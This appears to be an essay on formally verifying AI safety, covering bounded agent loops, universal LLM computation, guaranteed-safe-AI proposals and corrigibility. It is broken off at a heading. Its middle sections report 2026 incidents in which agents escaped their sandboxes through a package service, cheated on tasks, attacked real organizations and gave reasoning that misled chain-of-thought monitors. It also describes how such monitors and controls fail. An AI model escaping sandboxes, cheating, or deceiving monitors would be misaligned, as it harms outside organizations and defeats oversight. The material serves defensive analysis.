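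Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. To test this, let a program count as safe if it returns a number that is at least 0 for every input, and use this rule:

```
def change(old):
    def new(n):
        value = old(n)
        if value == 1:
            return -1
        return value + 2
    return new
```

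This rule meets all the assumptions of the theorem. For example, it turns a program that always returns 1 into one that always returns −1. But if the first program always returns 0, its successors return 2, 4, 6 and so on. Each successor computes something different from the last, and all of them are safe. The invariant is that the output is even and at least 0, so it is never 1. Adding 2 preserves this invariant.

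The same rule also shows that part of the pessimism is justified. A version of the earlier program simulates M on x for n steps, then returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. We know it is safe because it returns only 0 or 1. After one change under the rule, it returns −1 for some n if and only if M halts on x. So no algorithm can determine, for every program known to be safe, whether this rule will make it unsafe. As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't rule out a proof about a particular system, such as the one that starts at 0.

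Designers can also choose which changes a system may make to itself. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply if a system is limited to a small, fixed set of changes that never make a safe program unsafe, but notes that this limit sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The set doesn't always have to be small. The chess program can replace score with any of infinitely many other functions and still make only legal moves.

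Gumbau Mezquita proves another theorem, about checkers that only test a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. A program can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere, and it can keep doing so after every change. This limit of testing doesn't apply to checkers that inspect the code.

A system could also stop after each change and wait for a new check, because if it kept running, the new version would act before anyone had certified it. One proposal is to have a second AI do the checking. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to verify a general AI system would itself have to be a general AI system, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on.

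A proof checker doesn't need to be as capable as the system whose proofs it checks. As with CompCert's register assignments, an AI system could submit a proof before changing itself, showing that the new version keeps to its bounds, and the checker could stay the same while the system changed. The system would have to give up any safe change whose proof was too long for the checker or too hard to find.

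## Language-model agents connected to tools

A chess program can output only moves, and the rules determine which are legal, but a language model can write almost anything, and nobody can list in advance the texts it ought to produce. On its own, though, the model only produces text. An agent combines a language model with software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. That software can be a short, ordinary program, so we can prove things about it much as we did for fib.

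### The agent loop

Here is a simple agent:

```
def run_agent(task):
    text = task
    for step in range(50):
        reply = model(text, max_tokens=2000)
        call = read_call(reply)
        if call is None:
            return reply
        if call.name in tools:
            result = tools[call.name](call.argument)
        else:
            result = "There is no such tool."
        text = text + reply + result
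    return "Stopped after 50 steps."
```

On each pass, the model receives the text so far and writes a reply. The function read_call checks the reply for a request in an agreed format, such as "search: trains to Leeds". If there is no request, the reply is the final answer. Otherwise, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text.

We can prove that this agent writes at most 100,000 tokens, because it gives at most 50 replies of at most 2,000 tokens each. The loop also finishes if every tool call finishes, so a tool that might wait forever for a website needs a time limit.

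The agent also calls only the tools on its list. Only one line of the program runs a tool, and the program reaches that line only after finding the tool's name in the list. If the list contains "search" and "calculate", the program responds to a request to delete a file by reporting that there is no such tool. As with the chess program's legal moves, the proof works for any model, but it assumes that read_call only reads the model's reply and never executes it as code.

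The software can also force a reply to fit a format by preventing the model, at each step, from choosing any token that would break the format. Suppose each token is a single character and the reply must be one or more digits followed by a full stop. The software allows only a digit as the first token, and then digits or a full stop. The invariant is that the text so far is the beginning of some valid reply.

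This invariant isn't enough if there is also a token limit. With a limit of three tokens, the model could write "482" and have no token left for the full stop. We need the stronger invariant that the text so far can become a valid reply within the tokens that remain. The software can preserve it by allowing only a full stop as the third token.

### True, harmless and honest text

None of these bounds guarantees that the text is true. If the format allows only "yes" and "no", and a user asks whether a certain wild mushroom is safe to eat, both answers fit the format, but a wrong "yes" could kill the user. A checker would need information about mushrooms to determine which answer is right, and would also need information about what the reader will do with the answer to determine whether it is harmless. Checking for honesty would require comparing the answer with what the model believes, and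 researchers have no agreed way to read a model's beliefs, if it has any, from the numbers inside it.

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) argues that we can't even guarantee that a language model will never write a sentence advocating violence. The proof reuses the proxy program, this time as a language model that simulates an arbitrary program and writes such a sentence if the program stops.

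As before, this rules out a checker that is right about every language model, but not a guarantee for a particular one. For example, a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" never writes a sentence advocating violence. But if it answers "yes" to "Should I hit him?", it has still advocated violence. The harder problem is defining the property we want. The essay recommends reducing the risk of bad behaviour instead of trying to exclude it, and acknowledges that most alignment researchers already aim for this.

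### Running any program through a language model

The argument about violent sentences needs only a hypothetical language model that can simulate any program. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a real model with external memory can do this. Without external memory, a model that reads a limited amount of text and always picks the highest-scoring token is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

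Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a memory that stores values under names. On each pass, the surrounding software fetches a prompt from the memory, fills in some stored values and sends it to the model. The software then searches the reply for instructions such as "i += 1" and carries them out in the memory. One of these instructions selects the next prompt, and the system stops when the selection is "halt". The software does only simple pattern matching, so the system's ability to run any program can't come from the software alone.

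The prompts make the system imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program written on its tape. This one has 15 states and a tape of 0s and 1s. For example, if it reads a 0 in state A, it leaves the 0, moves one square right and switches to state B. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there are 29 cases to check. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 and confirmed that every reply was correct. The rest of the proof uses an invariant, showing that if the memory matches the machine's tape before a pass, it also matches afterwards.

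This proof covers a system containing a model with 540 billion parameters. It didn't require understanding any of them, because the loop only ever sends the model 29 different prompts, and Schuurmans had seen the reply to each. But the method was fragile. It didn't work with every model he considered, and he couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

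Although this system can run any program, it can only read and change its own memory. Like the register interpreter, it has no instruction for opening a network connection.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the external memory. The text can grow much longer than the model can read at once. The model reads it through a window that moves forward, and the software adds each new token to the end, so the text serves as the memory. With a single prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to simulate the same universal machine.

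Both results assume the system can run for as long as the program requires. In practice, as Schuurmans and colleagues note, a model stops writing when it produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. If the system with external memory could make only 50 calls to the model, it could carry out at most 50 steps of the Turing machine. The system without external memory is even slower, needing on the order of n³ steps to move one square to the right on a tape of n symbols. For 100 symbols, that is about a million steps, or ten times as many tokens as our agent can write.

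An agent with a limit always halts, so the halting problem doesn't arise. If the model and the tools always give the same response to the same input, we can find out whether the agent will write a particular sentence in response to a given task by running it to the end. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that safety is strictly unprovable for systems that can run every program doesn't apply to this agent.

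A token limit helps less in practice than in theory. If there are 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^500 possible tasks of 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all. The limit also has to cover everything the agent does. If the agent can save a file and someone restarts it every morning, it can continue the previous day's computation from the file, so limiting each run doesn't limit the total computation.

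### OpenAI's tests in July 2026

An agent that can run code usually runs it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, the agent can't reach the internet, whatever the model writes. In 2026, several agents reached the internet even though their developers had relied on this kind of argument, because each argument, though valid, had a false premise.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes had no internet access of their own, but could reach an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet for them. The isolation therefore depended on agents being able to use the service only to install software. Instead, the agents used it to reach the internet and to exchange messages, both of which OpenAI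 had intended to prevent. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The assumption had failed by late May, when an internal team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests.

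OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, that used the shared message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, so it didn't independently check the failures in May and June.

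The agents' goal would have been hard to predict. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. An effective barrier would have stopped them without anyone having to foresee this mistake.

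After the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It then built network controls intended to keep an agent off the internet even if one service fails. It also began to require automatic monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. No such monitor was running during the July tests, but OpenAI estimates that its current one would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that agents given ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That would make attacks rarer, but it wouldn't limit what an agent can do when it attempts one.

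### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations.

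Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and believed this was true. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the evaluations, so the models had no barrier to get past. A statement in a prompt may affect what a model writes, but it doesn't change what the computer can do.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed only 5,000 runs, chosen at random, it would have had about an 80 per cent chance of finding none of the six. The average is misleading because the risk depended heavily on the task. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

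The review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found while assembling records for METR and describes in a later assessment. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A sandbox may need a connection to the model, which usually runs on other computers, but by default it should have no others. Evaluators should also check that each task has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when it doesn't. In the prompt, they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a configuration error could make the second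 sentence false but would leave the instruction useful.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. It based this mainly on what the models had written in their chains of thought. For the later assessment, Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its behaviour didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the model believed.

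Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. But another new monitor, which reads chains of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on an agent's account can approve a harmful action when that account is false.

### OpenAI's second pause

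OpenAI's improvements after July did not prevent an agent in training from reaching the live internet on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that it sent at least 20 questions to another organization's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France".

*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false because the network restrictions had a gap.

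The monitoring raised an alert, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. Schneider's proof about monitors assumes that the monitor can stop the program before the forbidden step. This monitor reported the step after it had happened, so it couldn't enforce the bound.

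The training process had also correctly penalized the agent for going online. A penalty makes an agent less likely to go online again, but it doesn't remove the agent's internet access.

OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models with tools until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Kahn (2026) describes this in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* as a second attempt to improve security after the first proved inadequate. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* another case of an internal OpenAI model trying to get past its sandbox limits.

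### Runs with internet access switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes most of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

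These runs are evidence about whether agents with internet access will stay within their task. They aren't evidence against a claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet, because the testers had deliberately given them access. Even a low rate of violations adds up over many runs. If an agent took an unauthorized action in 5 per cent of its runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such run in 20 would be about 64 per cent. Mythos 5 ran without safeguards against misuse in hacking, so a model with them might behave differently.

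### What each tool adds

Since we can't predict what a model will write, a bound on an agent has to allow for every sequence of calls to its tools, with every possible argument. This is an over-approximation, like the test program that chose its branches arbitrarily. Every tool we add makes the set of possible sequences larger. The table shows what we could still guarantee about our 50-step agent as we add tools one by one, assuming that each works as described.

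| Tool added | What holds whatever the model writes |
|---|---|
| None | The agent affects the world only through people who read its answer |
| Read files in one folder | It changes no files and sees nothing in other folders |
| Email the user | Nobody but the user receives anything from it |
| Email any one address per call | It sends at most 50 emails |
| Run code on a computer with internet access | It does nothing beyond what that computer and its passwords allow |

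Tools can be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can both read private files and send email can email those files to a stranger, which it couldn't do with only one of those tools. One of Schneider's monitors could block all emails after the agent has read a file, but that would also stop an assistant from replying to letters, since it has to read them first.

An agent that can send email can also do harm without breaking any rule about tools. A fraudulent invoice and a genuine one can go through the same tool, in the same format, to the same person. To block only the fraudulent one, the software would have to check whether the text is true, and we couldn't guarantee the truth of the model's answers either. If a person approves each email instead, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement.

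A tool that runs code weakens the bound most. The agent still calls only the tools on its list, but this rules out very little, because one of those tools can do almost anything the computer can. Useful bounds then have to come from the sandbox where the code runs. In OpenAI's July tests, the sandbox included a service for installing software, since code often needs other packages to run. Removing the service would have made the isolation easier to establish, but it would also have limited what the agents could do.

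Narrower tools can preserve more of the bound. Suppose an agent has to pay a company's bills. We could give it a tool that pays only suppliers on a fixed list, and at most £100 at a time, instead of access to the bank account. In 50 steps it can spend at most £5,000. If the tool also keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would bring the month's spending above £2,000, restarting the agent doesn't get around the limit. The agent might still pay the wrong supplier, but the company can't lose more than £2,000 a month this way.

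## Proposals to prove a general AI system safe

The monthly limit on the bill-paying agent bounds how much money a company can lose, but not the harm caused if the agent fails to pay a hospital's electricity bill. To prove a bound on harm, we also need a description of how the agent's actions affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such descriptions and using them to prove AI systems safe.

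The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. "Safety" here covers the most important requirements of any kind, so it is broader than Alpern and Schneider's definition.

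### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a pavement, and a large neural network that nobody understands controls its speed. Every half second the network either brakes or proposes a top speed for the next half second. A small program decides whether to allow the proposal, and if it refuses, the robot brakes.

In the world model, the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second, the sensors locate everyone nearby, and people move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving.

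The program has to make sure the robot can still stop in time if it drives at the proposed speed for half a second and then brakes. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 1 metre in the first half second and another metre while braking, and stops after a total of 1.5 seconds. Someone running straight at it covers 4.5 metres in that time. The program can therefore allow this speed if the nearest person is more than 6.5 metres away. At 1 metre per second, the required distance falls to 3.75 metres.

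The invariant is that the robot, if it brakes now, will stop before anyone can reach it. Driving at an allowed speed and braking both preserve this. The proof holds for any network, like the proof that a chess program makes only legal moves, but any of its three parts could contain an error.

| Part | In this example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Braking, sensors and the speed of people | The pavement is icy, or a child runs out from behind a van |
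| Safety specification | No contact while moving | The robot stops across a wheelchair ramp, which the specification allows |
| Verifier | The distance calculation | The programmer forgot the half second before braking |

If ice halves the braking force, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 10.5 metres to stop instead of 6.5. The program would then allow speeds that it should refuse, even though the proof contains no mistake.

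The model allows people to move in any way up to a certain speed, rather than predicting what a particular person will do. The specification has to hold for every such movement. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in this way because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI system. They also want the robot to watch for signs that the model is wrong, such as slipping wheels, and to hand over to a backup controller if it finds any. The robot's backup can simply brake, but a car on a motorway needs one that can steer it to the side of the road.

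A proof can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has approved for n steps will meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 95 per cent for 50 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000 steps, or about eight minutes of driving. It is hard to justify a value for ε. An AI that searches for plans the model rates as safe will tend to find the cases where the model is wrong, so the model's error rate may be much higher than in ordinary use.

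Engineers can write the world model by hand for a robot or an aeroplane. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write it as a readable program, which human experts would then audit. They argue that an understandable world model may be easier to get than an understandable AI system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

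### Proofs from an untrusted AI

Two of the co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had earlier made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that powerful computers should run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets certain specifications. Drones and DNA synthesizers would also require a proof before acting. People would control the specifications, while AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

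Like the proposed add-on to Linux's eBPF verifier, this plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs. If the checker is correct, even a very intelligent and deceptive AI can't get it to accept an invalid proof.

However, the AI could submit a valid proof that starts from a false premise. If it helped write the world model, it might have introduced that premise itself. The 300 lines therefore protect us from bad reasoning but not from a bad model or specification.

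Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs running on this hardware won't usually be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI systems would then rewrite these as ordinary code. Nobody has yet rewritten a large language model as ordinary code that does the same job. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI might need to be a general AI system before it could put all its own knowledge into code. They hope a second AI with access to the first one's weights could extract the knowledge earlier.

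They also claim that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, since computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and that a malicious AI may find it.

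This is correct in principle for an exact description of a finite machine, because a list of everything the machine can do would serve as a proof. But as with the 300-bit machine, the list may be far too long to write down, and there may be no shorter proof. So the lack of a known proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the proposers' largest attempt to put their ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

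The programme has since moved away from that aim. In late 2025 it cancelled a phase that would have developed specialized AI models for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

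The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA says AI progress has refuted the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper restricts only the AI systems that run behind it, whereas secure software resists attacks from any system. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can make software harder to attack, but not that anyone can prove a general AI system harmless.

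### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that we can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

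Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesizer that provably makes nothing harmful. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, we would have to simulate the virus and the person's body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A simulation also needs data about its starting point. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to correct errors in the map. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the requirements for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

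Dickson criticizes a much broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make about their easier tasks, which include building synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating anyone's body. But Dickson's objection does apply to their more ambitious example, an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. That AI would need a model of how molecules cause disease, including molecules that aren't on any list.

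The other reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. The robot's model covers a person running towards it without simulating the person's cells. Over-approximation works well when a simple limit, such as a top speed, is enough to prove the property. It doesn't help much with an AI that gives advice. If the model allows readers to do anything after reading a sentence, then any sentence might lead to harm, and the verifier can't approve any of them. To approve useful advice, the verifier needs a narrower model of what people will do, and nobody knows how to justify one.

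Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can make reliable plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI needs to know only one way to cause harm, whereas ruling out harm requires accounting for every way it could happen.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's further objection that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Goertzel also raises a doubt that is harder to answer, about whether such a proof is possible for any AI we would have the resources to run.

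Finally, Dickson asks how we would know that a proof describes the machine actually in use. Someone might have added a hidden circuit, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the computer it runs on. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continual inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, which would make it harder to substitute a different machine. Ammann lists this as a problem that still needs research.

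### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, we would have to specify which effects to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. People disagree about which borderline cases count as harm, and forbidding only advice that the chatbot itself believes is harmful would again require a way to read its beliefs.

Another option is to use something measurable in place of harm. For example, we might require a medical chatbot not to increase hospital admissions. But the chatbot could meet this requirement by persuading sick people to stay at home. Admissions may be a reasonable measure of harm while nobody is trying to influence them, but not when a capable system has a reason to keep them low. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

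A fixed limit on the probability of harm can rule out actions that make harm less likely. Suppose a specification forbids any action after which a patient has more than a 1 per cent chance of dying. It would rule out an operation with a 2 per cent risk of death, even if the patient has a 50 per cent chance of dying without it. Ammann's plan includes specifications that compare the probability of harm with what would happen if the system did nothing. These would permit the operation, but they require the world model to predict correctly what would happen both with and without it.

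AI systems could learn a specification from people's choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. A wrong specification could therefore fit all the data. Other strategies are to specify narrow properties that are sufficient for safety, or to specify the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts. For example, we can specify that a car mustn't hit a pedestrian without defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to its camera.

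Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. They add that AI systems could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so people can decide which is right. This would catch many mistakes, but not those that both specifications share.

### The cost of proof

Even a small kernel like seL4 took years to prove correct, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with a system's size. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the effort to come at the start, because researchers could reuse good specifications and verification tools for each new AI system, whereas thorough testing has to start over every time.

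Dickson agrees that AI will help with finding proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and data, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. He argues that an AI as capable as a human expert would only add more experts, and that by the time we have a far more capable one, it will be too late. He underestimates how much work large numbers of fast, cheap experts could do. But he correctly identifies the part of the work that a proof checker can't verify, such as a description of how people respond to advice.

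According to Ammann's plan, as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that help people write and audit them.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He thinks developers who offered only verified software would lose out to those who offered general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified code to run as fast as the neural networks it replaces, but that comparison applies only if someone has managed to write the code.

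### The 2026 trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, March 2026) argues that some of these difficulties are permanent because no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. "Tractable" here means that the procedure's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Any two of the three are possible together. Reluplex, for example, is sound and complete in principle but can take exponential time, while interval analysis is fast and sound but sometimes gives no verdict.

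Part of the argument relies on Rice's theorem and on the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, these results rule out a checker that is fast, sound and complete for every network.

Agarwal presents a second barrier as independent of the first. A fast checker can test only finitely many inputs, and a good system and a bad one might behave the same on all of them. Like Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about testing, this barrier applies only to checkers that run the system, not to ones that read its code.

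Agarwal's own example illustrates the difference. Each classifier has a threshold θ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A checker that reads the code only has to compare θ with 0.05. Even a checker that can't read the code could test the input 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 means that it is 0.05 or more, so the checker would wrongly reject only the aligned classifier with θ exactly 0.05.

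Agarwal proves that a checker with n tests wrongly rejects a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But the proof sets the limit for θ after the tests are fixed. In practice, we would normally know the limit before choosing the tests.

Agarwal also trained a small network with 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. Interval analysis could prove this for up to 49 per cent of the square. For the whole square, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal treats the result as confirmation of the second barrier, but interval analysis often gives loose bounds, and dividing the square into smaller pieces might have given tighter ones. The network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may also have been below 0.5 in parts of the square.

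If we want a sound and tractable checker, we have to give up completeness, which means it will refuse some safe actions. How much that matters depends on what happens after a refusal. A DNA synthesizer that refuses a harmless order delays an experiment. The delivery robot can't move when anyone is within 1.5 metres, because a person could run that far before the robot began to brake. It would get stuck on a busy pavement, even though people rarely run at robots.

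Refusals also add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent needs approval for each of 50 steps, all of them safe, and the checker approves 99 per cent of safe steps. If the refusals are independent, the agent would complete about 61 per cent of its tasks without a refusal. If the checker approves only 90 per cent, the agent would complete about one task in 200, and its owners would be tempted to switch the checker off.

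A developer could reduce this drawback by training the agent to propose steps that its checker can approve, just as the seL4 team designed a kernel that they could verify. Nobody knows how much ability a general AI system would lose this way.

### Corrigibility and limited horizons

We could specify that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, instead of specifying everything that people value. Researchers call such a system corrigible. Nayebi's *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarizes two papers on this idea.

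The first concerns how much information people and AI systems must exchange to agree approximately on a set of objectives. In the worst case, the amount grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of participants, even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that we should look for a small set of objectives.

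The second paper proposes five, in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Suppose one plan keeps the off switch working and earns 3 points for the task, while another disables the switch and earns 1,000. If the agent adds up its points, and a working switch is worth 1 point, it will choose the second plan. If it ranks the switch strictly above the task, it will choose the first, because no number of task points can make up for losing the switch.

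Nayebi proves that the best strategy for an agent with these objectives is corrigible, and that this remains true over many steps and for any successors the agent builds. The proof covers a mathematical game in which a person can switch the agent off and neither side sees everything, and it doesn't assume the person is rational. If the agent learns its objectives or plans its actions imperfectly, the bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors.

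The guarantee therefore applies to an agent that actually has these objectives, at least approximately. It doesn't cover how to train such an agent or how to confirm that the training worked. Nayebi regards using this scheme with current language models as an open question.

A commenter on the summary raised a problem with strict priorities. If one action has a 99.9999 per cent chance of meeting the first objective and another has a 99.9998 per cent chance, the agent must choose the first action, even if it is much worse in every other respect. An agent that is always slightly uncertain might never consider its other objectives. Nayebi answered that the first four objectives test only the next step, so they don't depend on long-range predictions. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that really treats them that way.

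Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever do something catastrophic. The proof reduces the halting problem to this question, and it covers agents that someone may have hacked. A randomized algorithm can tractably check a fixed number of steps, with a small chance of error. Nayebi recommends repeating these checks for as long as the agent operates.

An agent can do something within the checked period that causes harm afterwards, such as scheduling a fraudulent payment for next month. The specification for each period must therefore forbid setting up later harm as well as causing immediate harm, which again requires a world model.

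### Bounds on the probability of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that harm is impossible or a proven upper limit on its probability, such as one in a million per year. A regulator could then decide what risk is acceptable and check whether a system's proven limit is low enough. The limit would still depend on the world model and on the definition of harm.

Their definition also allows an estimate that approaches the true limit as the verifier does more computing. This is much weaker, because the estimate could be badly wrong at whatever point we stop. They say elsewhere that strong guarantees need a verifier that can report how much it has left unchecked.

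Testing alone can also give a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is too optimistic, even if conditions stay the same. A car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure. Conditions may also change, for instance if other drivers learn that they can cut in front of the car.

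Dickson considers any figure about a physical system an estimate rather than a guarantee. He would not object to using formal models for rough estimates, but he points out that a 1 per cent risk of making a dangerous pathogen is far less reassuring than a proof that it can't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing useful but insufficient for advanced systems, partly because a deceptive AI might recognize a test and behave well only until it ends.

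### Safety cases

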